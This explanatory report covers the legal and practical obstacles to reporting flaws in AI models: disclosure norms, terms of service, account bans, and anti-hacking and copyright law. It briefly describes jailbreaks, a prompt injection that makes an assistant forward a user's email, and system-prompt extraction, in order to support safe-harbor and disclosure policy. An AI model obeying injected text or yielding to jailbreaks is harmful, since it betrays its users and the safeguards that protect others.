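# Why Flaws in AI Models Are Hard to Report: Legal Risk, Missing Contact Points and Disclosure Without Fixes

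## How software flaws are reported, and what differs with AI models

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way for an outsider to report a security flaw in software. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and the details are made public afterwards. Security researchers and software companies developed this practice over about thirty years for products such as operating systems and web browsers. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now receive reports of different problems, such as a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon or a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants. Coordinated disclosure only partly suits these reports. Some people who find such a flaw tell nobody, some tell the wrong office, and some post it online while it is still unfixed.

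Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, according to the university's July 2026 article *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This is a practitioner's impression, since nobody can count reports that were never sent.

### The terms

The broadest word is "flaw". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper that presents an open-source form for reporting faults in AI systems, define it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be explicit or merely implied. Their wording stays close to the definition of a software vulnerability in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which covers security policies only. (CERT/CC is the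 CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and the companies affected; CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.)

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behavior outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model. Reviewers can then check the model's behavior against a written statement. But a developer who writes a vague statement has fewer flaws to answer for, a problem the broader definition avoids.

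| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behavior that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy | A hiring assistant ranks equally qualified applicants lower when their names suggest a particular ethnic group |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | A defect in a chatbot's website lets a stranger read a customer's conversations |
| Incident | A real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation | A traveler loses money after an airline's chatbot invents a refund rule |
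| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block | A message gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison |
| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests | One technique gets answers about poisons, explosives and malicious software alike |
| Prompt injection | Text in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if the user had written it | An assistant summarizing a web page forwards the user's email because of a sentence on that page |

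"Universal" here refers to the range of requests a jailbreak works on. The same jailbreak may or may not work on other companies' models, and every company whose model is affected needs to be told.

The field has not settled on its terms. Longpre and colleagues also list "hazard" and define it, like "vulnerability", as conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers favor "hazard", while security professionals favor "vulnerability". Reserving "vulnerability" for cases with a possible attacker is useful because it distinguishes them from cases like the biased hiring assistant, which can do harm without one.

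### One bug, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo viewer runs code hidden in an image file when it opens a certain kind of damaged image. An attacker could take over a victim's computer by getting them to open such a file. CERT/CC distinguishes five main roles in handling a flaw like this: the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor who makes the product, the deployer who has to install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator who helps the others communicate and work together.

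The researcher privately sends the vendor a report of the bug, including the program's version, a sample file and the steps that trigger it. The vendor acknowledges the report, and its analysts then triage it, checking whether the bug is real and ranking it against other pending work. A valid report may still wait a while, because a development team rarely has time to deal with every report on arrival.

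Meanwhile the researcher keeps the details secret for a limited period, called the embargo, which is commonly 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, sets that deadline for each report it sends. The team publishes its report 30 days after the vendor releases a fix, or at the deadline if there is no fix by then. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publicly names the vendor, the product, and the report and deadline dates within about a week of reporting, while the other details stay under embargo. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists reports sent to Apple on October 30, 2026, with deadlines on January 28, 2027.

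During the embargo, the vendor writes a patch and the reporter confirms that it works. Both then publish advisories that describe the bug and the fix. The bug usually gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that the non-profit MITRE manages, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. Deployers still have to install the patch, and Willis points out that the end user remains exposed until the update is on the device.

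A coordinator joins when the vendor does not answer, or when several vendors ship the same faulty code. CERT/CC, one such coordinator, checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaws are minor or because it lacks the staff. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans publication, typically for 45 days after it first tries to make contact. It warns other companies whose products include the code, circulates a draft one to two weeks before publication, and then publishes an advisory called a Vulnerability Note. If the vendor does not reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then normally publishes the note anyway. The reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time. If a vendor is known to threaten or retaliate against reporters, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that the reporter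 may ask a coordinator to relay the report anonymously.

### How the custom arose

CERT/CC began as a response to the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that spread through research and defense computers on the early internet in November 1988. According to Communications of the ACM, the worm led to the creation of a Computer Emergency Response Team at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh on November 14. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon research agency that founded the team, reasoned that the network had too many kinds of machine for any one organization to have all the necessary expertise. It wanted a central team that would know whom to call, and it asked the team to help researchers find and repair vulnerabilities as well as respond to attacks. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, which CERT/CC publishes, dates the team's work on coordinated disclosure from 1988.

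People still disagreed about what outsiders and vendors owed each other. Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* describes two positions. Supporters of full disclosure wanted every detail published at once, because attackers might already be using the bug and users could not defend themselves against a bug they had not heard of. Supporters of "responsible" disclosure wanted the vendor to have time to write a patch first, because publication reveals the bug to attackers who did not know about it. Compromises appeared around 2000. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts that a researcher who wrote as "rain forest puppy" posted guidelines called the RFPolicy, whose second version gave vendors five working days to reply to a report. Under a policy that took effect in October 2000, CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch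 (CERT/CC, 2000).

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* justifies publishing a flaw without a patch on the grounds that researchers who see no responsible way to disclose flaws often feel forced to go public to make the vendor act. A fixed date gives the vendor time to fix the flaw but doesn't let it block publication. People still disagree about how many days the vendor should get, but most software vendors and researchers accept some arrangement of this kind.

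In a vulnerability disclosure program, the vendor publishes an address for reports and the rules for testing and disclosure, but need not pay anyone. In a bug bounty program, the vendor also pays for accepted reports. *The platformization of cybersecurity* notes that disclosure is much older than the bounty business, in which a few firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now connect researchers with client companies. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers who work in these programs and described insecure gig work. The contract that may come with the payment matters more for disclosure, because a vendor can use it to require silence indefinitely.

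### Where AI models break the pattern

The photo viewer behaves in much the same way each time it opens the bad file. A language model composes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly by chance, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and a forbidden answer on the next. Reproducing a flaw therefore means measuring how often it occurs. Cattell and colleagues write that a model has no distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states, and that a report about it has to meet some threshold of statistical validity.

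If a jailbreak succeeds in 5 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, an analyst at the company who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60) and may close the report as not reproducible. An attacker who tries it sixty times has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The analyst and the reporter can honestly disagree about whether the flaw exists unless the report states how many tries succeeded, out of how many, and on which version of the model. But users of a hosted model often cannot see its version, and once the company has changed the model, nobody outside can repeat the test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version and the route of access (website, programming interface or another company's product), yet most of the reporting forms the researchers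 compared collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

Some errors are normal. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly worthless, while a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. There are also outputs that a developer would not accept even once. Most reports fall between these extremes, and a company can reject a valid one by saying that the system performs within its expected error rate. An outsider usually has no data to check that claim.

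It is also less clear when a flaw in a model has been repaired. The photo viewer's programmers can find and correct the lines of code that mishandle the image, but a model has no such lines to correct for a jailbreak. The developer may train the model further or add a filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Either may make the bad output rarer without eliminating it, and tests cannot easily show which has happened. If a jailbreak fails 100 times in a row after the repair, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* reports that in conversations with AI developers and researchers, it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

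People who work on jailbreaks disagree about how hard they are to fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing non-profit FAR.AI, quote Google's position that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and that disclosure programs are therefore the wrong tool. They reply that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions could be right, because a company can block a known technique quickly even if the underlying weakness takes years of work. In that case, an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed needs either an agreed test of what counts as fixed or a set end date.

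Fixes can be easier to distribute for AI models than for other software. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for all users at once, without anyone having to install a patch. Open-weight models lack this advantage, because anyone may download their files and the old copies stay in use.

A single flaw may also affect several developers. When many software products include the same faulty library, a coordinator can use the shared code to work out whom to warn. Jailbreaks, however, can work on models from rival companies that share no code that outsiders can inspect, so the finder has to test each model, under each company's rules, to learn which ones are affected. A flaw in one model can also spread to dozens of products built on it, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and McIlvenny says that reporters often notify only one vendor. Longpre and colleagues found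 that companies do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each one. Their FLARE-AI form can send one report to several recipients, including CERT/CC, whose staff can coordinate disclosure across companies if they think the case warrants it.

Finally, many AI flaws are not security flaws. The CVE catalog defines a vulnerability as a weakness that, when exploited, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The biased hiring assistant leaks no confidential data, runs without interruption and has not been tampered with, so its bias falls outside this definition. Even attacks on machine-learning systems have fitted the catalog badly. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted two machine-learning entries that MITRE recognized. A weakness that researchers found in the security company Cylance's malware detector had received a note from CERT/CC but no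 CVE number.

Behavioral reports are also harder to judge. Cattell and colleagues imagine that an independent auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and someone later reports that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. The report may be correct or may reflect a skewed sample, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers document what each model is for and that an independent panel settle disputes. Without such measures, the company decides whether a report about its own model is valid.

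### Where a report can fail

Testing an AI model can itself break the developer's rules. A researcher can examine ordinary software, such as a photo viewer, on her own machine, but most prominent AI models run on the developer's servers and require an account. The account comes with a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, and violating it also violates the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of leading companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies could enforce them by closing accounts or going to court. These restrictions have led to proposals for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules.

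A researcher who has tested a model anyway may have nowhere to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many developers offer no official channel. Where a channel exists, its operators may rule the report out of scope, or accept it only if the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing the finding, in some cases even after the flaw is fixed. A researcher who has no channel or refuses to sign can still post the jailbreak on social media, where anyone can use it until the developer notices.

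## Terms of service and account suspensions

Several AI companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who were testing their models. Their contracts with users leave them free to do so.

### How a safety test breaches the terms

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. The developer's usage policy forbids users to ask for help with weapons or to try to get around the model's safeguards. She can only test the safeguards by trying to get around them, so her first test prompt breaks the policy and breaches her contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, require individual users to follow the company's usage policies and separately forbid them to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Neither rule has an exception for people who intend to report what they find.

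Careful testing can break further rules. To measure how often a jailbreak succeeds, a researcher has to send the same prompt many times, normally with a script. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid extracting output automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual users of the chatbot Claude, forbid bots and scripts unless the user has Anthropic's explicit permission or a key to its programming interface (API). The researcher can run her script through the API instead, but OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety mitigations also covers its business and API customers.

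Suspending an account is cheaper for a developer than suing the user. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user breached its terms or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Anthropic may cut off access without notice if it believes a user has breached its terms, and in that case it owes no refund on the subscription.

A developer can also go to court. OpenAI and its users agree to settle most disputes by arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial, but either side may still ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop) against unauthorized use or abuse of the service. Anthropic's users agree that a breach of its rules of use would cause irreparable harm, and they give up the right to oppose an injunction or to demand that Anthropic prove actual damage. They also promise to cover the company's losses from a breach, including reasonable lawyers'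 fees, and to litigate in San Francisco wherever they live. OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations to promise to cover its losses. Whether a breach of the terms is also a crime depends on anti-hacking law.

One of Anthropic's clauses covers much more than jailbreaks. It prohibits using the service in a way that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". As worded, this could cover a test for racial bias if the result would embarrass the company. Anthropic may not have intended this reading, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

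These rules affect reporting as well as testing. To show the developer that a flaw exists, a researcher normally has to hand over the prompts that produced it, and those prompts are evidence that she broke the rules.

### Seven companies in March 2024

In their 2024 paper on safe harbors, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked, among other things, whether each company had a program for outside researchers, a bug bounty for security flaws, and a way to access more than the model's final answers. All seven had a usage policy. The table shows their findings on the three points that matter most to a researcher who has just lost an account.

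| Company | Explained in detail how it enforces its policy | Gave users a reason for enforcement | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

No company did all three, and none told users specifically why a given prompt broke the rules, so researchers who wanted to appeal would often have had to guess the reason for the decision.

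Cohere scored badly on enforcement but was unusually open about testing. In 2024, its usage policy banned misuse but allowed intentional stress tests and adversarial attacks on the company's API, provided that testers immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the attack responsibly.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that accounts were suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. It leaves out the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did, how long they lost access, or whether the company had some other reason to act. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, although many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

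### Reid Southen and Midjourney

The only case that Longpre and colleagues describe by name is that of Reid Southen, an artist who tested Midjourney's image generator. He found what he and Gary Marcus, in a January 2024 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification and gave no refunds. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

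Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. Under the terms, if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, Midjourney would "come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers who test whether a generator copies protected images have to ask it for such images, so they had reason to think the threat covered them. Meta's license for Llama 2, an open-weight model, instead ended the user's right to the model if its outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

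Southen co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. It is also hard to reconcile with the table above. The paper credits Midjourney with an appeals process, but its introduction cites Southen's article as evidence that researchers lost accounts with no opportunity to appeal. Midjourney may have added the process later, or it may have existed formally but been of no use to him.

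His research was about copyright, and Midjourney had a commercial reason to dislike it regardless of his methods. The case shows how easily a company can cut off a critic's access, but it is weaker evidence of how companies treat someone who privately reports a jailbreak.

### The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

New versions of both companies' usage policies took effect in November 2026, and both still forbid outsiders to test safeguards without permission.

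OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" among the forbidden uses, next to weapons development and real-money gambling. A 2025 copy of the policies also bans unsolicited testing. The current policies permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only within the limits of a passage about training rival models, so it would be risky for a researcher to treat this as permission to try jailbreaks. OpenAI may also grant case-by-case exceptions, possibly with written terms, but each covers only the approved partner and use.

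OpenAI has encouraged the work that this rule forbids. Its *Sharing & publication policy* lists the misuse of its systems among topics for research and includes the question of what "red teaming" approaches (ways of attacking a system to find its weaknesses) people could develop. The *Terms of Use* bind users both to this policy and to the usage policies, which ban red teaming unless someone asked for it. Longpre and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that it was unclear how OpenAI's statements in favor of outside evaluation related to its terms.

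Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally bypassing guardrails, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the policy's effective date as November 12, 2026 on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy allows security research on computer systems with the owner's authorization or within a bug bounty. That passage covers using Claude to examine other systems and does not permit attacks on Claude's own safeguards.

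| | OpenAI (policies effective November 20, 2026) | Anthropic (policy effective November 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Is adversarial testing forbidden? | Yes, if it is unsolicited or circumvents safeguards | Yes, without prior authorization |
| Does the policy exempt research? | No general exemption for safety testing; case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | No general exemption; authorization case by case |
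| Is there an appeal? | Yes | Yes, through a form that requires the user to log in to the banned account |

The table covers the usage policies only. Some developers make separate promises to researchers, and these can soften the rules for people who qualify.

Anthropic gives some protection to people who find a flaw by accident. Triggering an automatic block does not by itself violate the policy, and the company provides an email address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful output, so a user who receives dangerous output without seeking it can report it without admitting to a violation. But a researcher who deliberately elicits the same output has broken the rules, and the policy does not promise to treat her more leniently for reporting it.

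Anthropic may also now act if it suspects that users may have violated the rules, whereas an earlier version of the policy reserved the right to suspend them if it learned that they had. However, the new wording lists a warning among the possible responses, which the earlier wording did not. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March, describes exceptions for government customers but none for independent researchers.

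Users can lose more than access to the chatbot. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* reproduces a clause that lets Google close a user's whole Google account, which for many people would include their email, over severe or repeated violations of its generative AI policies.

### What happens after a ban

Longpre and colleagues did not find an appeals process at Anthropic in March 2024, but the company now has one. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users must log in to reach the appeal form, and replies are taking longer than normal. According to the same page, Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the amount of prohibited activity across the whole account, so one student's experiments could lead to a warning for a laboratory that shares the account. Anthropic can also put a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, even when a member's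 own account is in good standing.

Banned users can normally export their data, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Its consumer terms also allow it to delete a user's material after ending her access. A researcher who kept her transcripts only in her account could therefore lose the evidence for her report. She can guard against this by saving every prompt and answer elsewhere, with the date and model version, before an automated system flags the test.

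Few appeals against account bans succeed. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4 percent of the appeals and roughly one in 700 bans. In the following six months, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a website for programmers, about 3.3 percent of appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025.

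These figures cover all users whom Anthropic banned for breaking its terms, including people in unsupported countries, and do not show how many were researchers. The low success rate could mean that most bans were correct or that reviewers rarely change a decision. Still, a researcher who depends on Claude for her other work could reasonably conclude that she shouldn't count on getting her account back.

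OpenAI's users can appeal too, through its support team. OpenAI warns users about certain violations before it deactivates an account, which gives them a chance to stop, but someone running a safety test would have to abandon the test to do so.

### Do the terms deter research?

Longpre et al. argue that terms of service and the risk of account suspension discourage research on AI flaws. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who test AI systems. They heard of researchers who wait for someone else to try a method first, then copy it if that person isn't punished. Some choose milder subjects, such as text attacks instead of disturbing images. Others share a finding only with close contacts, or delay publication, because they don't know what the company will tolerate.

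This testimony helps explain how researchers think, but it cannot show how common the fear is. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research, including those put off by legal uncertainty, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the authors were also campaigning for protection from suspension and lawsuits, and people who had bad experiences with companies were perhaps more likely to join them, which would make it look larger.

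Published research suggests that the terms did not stop determined academics. The same paper cites about twenty studies, most from 2023, in which researchers attacked language or image models after release. Several of the paper's authors had written some of these studies. One of them, Zheng-Xin Yong, worked on a study that jailbroke GPT-4 using prompts in languages with little training text. The study was published even though OpenAI's rules forbade jailbreaks at the time.

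The risk of account suspension is more likely to change which models researchers study than to stop their research altogether. Most outside testing reportedly concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and run on their own computers without an account. But downloading Llama 2 also let researchers examine its internal workings, which a hosted chatbot does not allow, so fear of suspension alone doesn't explain its popularity.

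Longpre and colleagues cite an *Ars Technica* report from November 2023 in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. That number can't be applied to AI, since X is one company with an unusually litigious owner, but it shows that a survey can find researchers who quit if it is designed to. They also point out that AI developers have more control than social networks do, because a chatbot's answers are visible only to the account holder, while posts on a social network are often public.

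Lawsuits are a less immediate threat than suspensions. The 2024 paper describes legal threats against security researchers and journalists, but in its closest example from generative AI, no company sued a researcher. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI argued in its defense that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A newspaper with lawyers can withstand such an accusation, but a graduate student who could not afford to defend a lawsuit might drop her project on hearing of it, even if the chance of being sued is tiny.

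The terms probably discourage some research, especially by people without an institution behind them, but the evidence does not support an estimate of how much. There is stronger evidence that the terms affect which models researchers test and whom they tell about flaws than that they stop researchers from testing altogether.

### Why developers keep these rules

Developers have a serious reason for a broad ban. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a chemist, a safety researcher or a terrorist, and an attacker can also claim to be doing research. A working recipe is dangerous even in the hands of someone with good intentions, who can lose it or publish it.

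The number of bans makes it harder to judge each case individually. In late 2024, Anthropic was banning about 6,000 accounts a day, far too many to interview each user about their motives. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell legitimate researchers from malicious users without a notable burden on the developer, but they think the problem can be solved.

One answer is to vet people in advance, as OpenAI does with approved partners. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences that can give qualified applicants access with adjusted safeguards. These programs help professionals whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked, but they don't suit researchers testing whether the ordinary safeguards hold, because those researchers need the version everyone else uses.

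Advance approval also lets a company choose its own examiners. In the 2024 discussions, researchers had the strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee improved an applicant's chances of getting into the company's access programs, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. Their impression is not a measured result, but a company does have little reason to hurry an application from someone who is likely to embarrass it.

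Longpre and colleagues add that a ban may deter university researchers but not people who plan to commit crimes with a chatbot, since criminals will not worry about breaching a contract. Developers can fairly reply that the ban is meant less to deter attackers than to justify closing their accounts. But OpenAI already reserves the right to suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm, whether or not they broke a specific rule, so it could permit good-faith testing in writing and lose little of its power to remove attackers.

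A company would still have to decide which users were testing in good faith. Cohere's old rule required testers to report forbidden output immediately. An attacker has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, so a quick report gives the company evidence of good faith that it couldn't get from the prompt alone. However, an attacker might report one jailbreak and keep another secret. The rule also fails if an automatic system closes a researcher's account before she has gathered enough runs to report.

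## Anti-hacking, copyright and illegal-content law

A researcher who breaks a developer's terms can lose her account and might face a contract claim. In the United States, companies could also sue her, and the government could prosecute her, under two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes unauthorized access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Courts have rarely had to decide how these laws apply to someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot. The law on child sexual abuse material is clearer and much harsher on testers.

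### What counts as unauthorized access

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A stranger who breaks into a company's server acts without authorization. A person exceeds authorized access if she is allowed to use the computer but uses it to obtain or alter information she is not entitled to obtain or alter.

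A first, basic offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain. A company can also sue, but in most cases only if the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year. In 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the act in a dispute with the airline Ryanair, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved losses of $5,000. A company's spending on investigating a violation can count toward the $5,000, so a developer might reach that amount with staff time alone.

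For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's written rules made access unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which could make violating a usage policy a crime. The Supreme Court answered part of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000. He logged in with valid credentials, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Someone entitled to the information does not violate the act by obtaining it for an improper reason.

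The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. That question matters a great deal to people who test AI models.

Suppose a researcher logs in to a chatbot with her own account and uses a jailbreak to get instructions for making a poison. Her lawyer would argue that her access was authorized, because the developer lets every user send prompts and read the answers. The lawyer would add that the developer objects to what she asked for, and that under *Van Buren* an improper purpose does not turn authorized access into a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The developer's lawyer would reply that the safeguards or the usage policy barred access to certain answers and that she obtained them anyway. *Van Buren* favors the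 researcher but does not rule out the developer's argument.

She could add that the act protects information in the computer, whereas the model wrote the instructions only after she asked, so no restricted file contained them. This argument fails for stored text, such as the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message) or another customer's conversation, which is about the closest thing a chatbot has to a restricted file.

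In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which would have broken the sites' terms. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. concluded that breaking the terms would not in itself violate the CFAA. Other courts do not have to follow that decision.

A researcher who returns to a service after being banned runs a bigger legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected Facebook users' data with their permission. Facebook sent the company a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address, but the company switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that breaching the terms of use was not enough to make the company liable, but that continuing after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission was. A notice closing a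 researcher's account resembles Facebook's letter, though she could argue that an automated notice is less clear than a lawyer's letter, or that the service still invites anyone to sign up. The decision predates *Van Buren*, which did not involve withdrawn permission.

Companies have begun to describe prompts as hacking. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly using prompts to extract the chatbot's system prompt. Its claims included a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A developer could make the same claim against a researcher.

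In the better-known accusation, OpenAI alleged that *The New York Times* had paid someone to hack its products. OpenAI made the claim in February 2024, when it asked a federal court to dismiss parts of the newspaper's copyright suit. It said the tester had needed tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that broke OpenAI's terms, to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. The filing did not ask the court to hold the newspaper liable for hacking, and it created no law, but it shows how a developer may describe adversarial testing when the results hurt it. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the case as moving toward summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide claims without a trial, and focuses on whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on copyrighted text.

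### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges when the evidence shows that a person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. To meet its definition, the person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

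Under the policy, prosecutors also should not treat a breach of a public website's terms as unauthorized access in itself. The department's example was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. This rule helps people who study bias as well as security researchers. However, the department considers people unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked their permission, for instance through a clear written order to stop that they received and understood. Someone who opens a new account after a ban therefore cannot rely on the terms-of-service rule and would have to show that they were doing security research.

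It is unclear how much AI testing counts as security research. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write malicious software probably reveals a security flaw, but it is less clear that a hiring assistant has one if it marks down applicants from one ethnic group. In April 2024 the head of the department's computer-crime section stressed the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems in a letter to the Copyright Office. The letter suggests that federal prosecutors are not eager to charge such researchers, but it did not extend the 2022 policy to them.

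The policy instructs federal prosecutors but gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court. Developers can still sue under the CFAA, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state computer-crime laws. A later attorney general could also withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

### Section 1201 and the 2024 petition

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure, such as encryption or a password, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention is a violation even if the person makes no illegal copy. A court can award the copyright owner between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and willful circumvention for commercial gain is a crime. AI systems contain computer programs that copyright probably protects, so a developer might claim that its safeguards are access controls and that a jailbreak circumvents them.

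Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Petitioners have to prove that the ban is stopping lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years. Showing that the uses are valuable isn't enough. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but researchers doubted that it covered tests for bias and other harmful output.

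According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful output. A group of academics that included Longpre also supported the petition. The supporters settled on the term "trustworthiness research" for tests of discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other problems outside security.

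The software industry group ACT and several copyright owners' groups opposed the petition. The organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs said that because manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, a broad exemption might let people break the protection on films. Opponents also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break. They said the obstacle was the developers' terms of service, and that the Copyright Office could not release anyone from a contract.

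Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, limited the proposal to generative AI that companies run on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because all the evidence concerned those systems. The supporters had proposed requiring researchers to get permission from the system's owner, but she dropped that condition because the people who wanted the exemption were those who lacked permission.

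She then went through the three barriers that researchers said they had to get past.

**Accounts.** A login system is a clear example of a digital lock, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban, borrowing a colleague's account, or using a valid account in ways the terms forbid. In each case they gave the system genuine credentials. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using genuine credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacked permission to use them. The Register agreed that this conduct falls outside section 1201, but added that she was not approving it.

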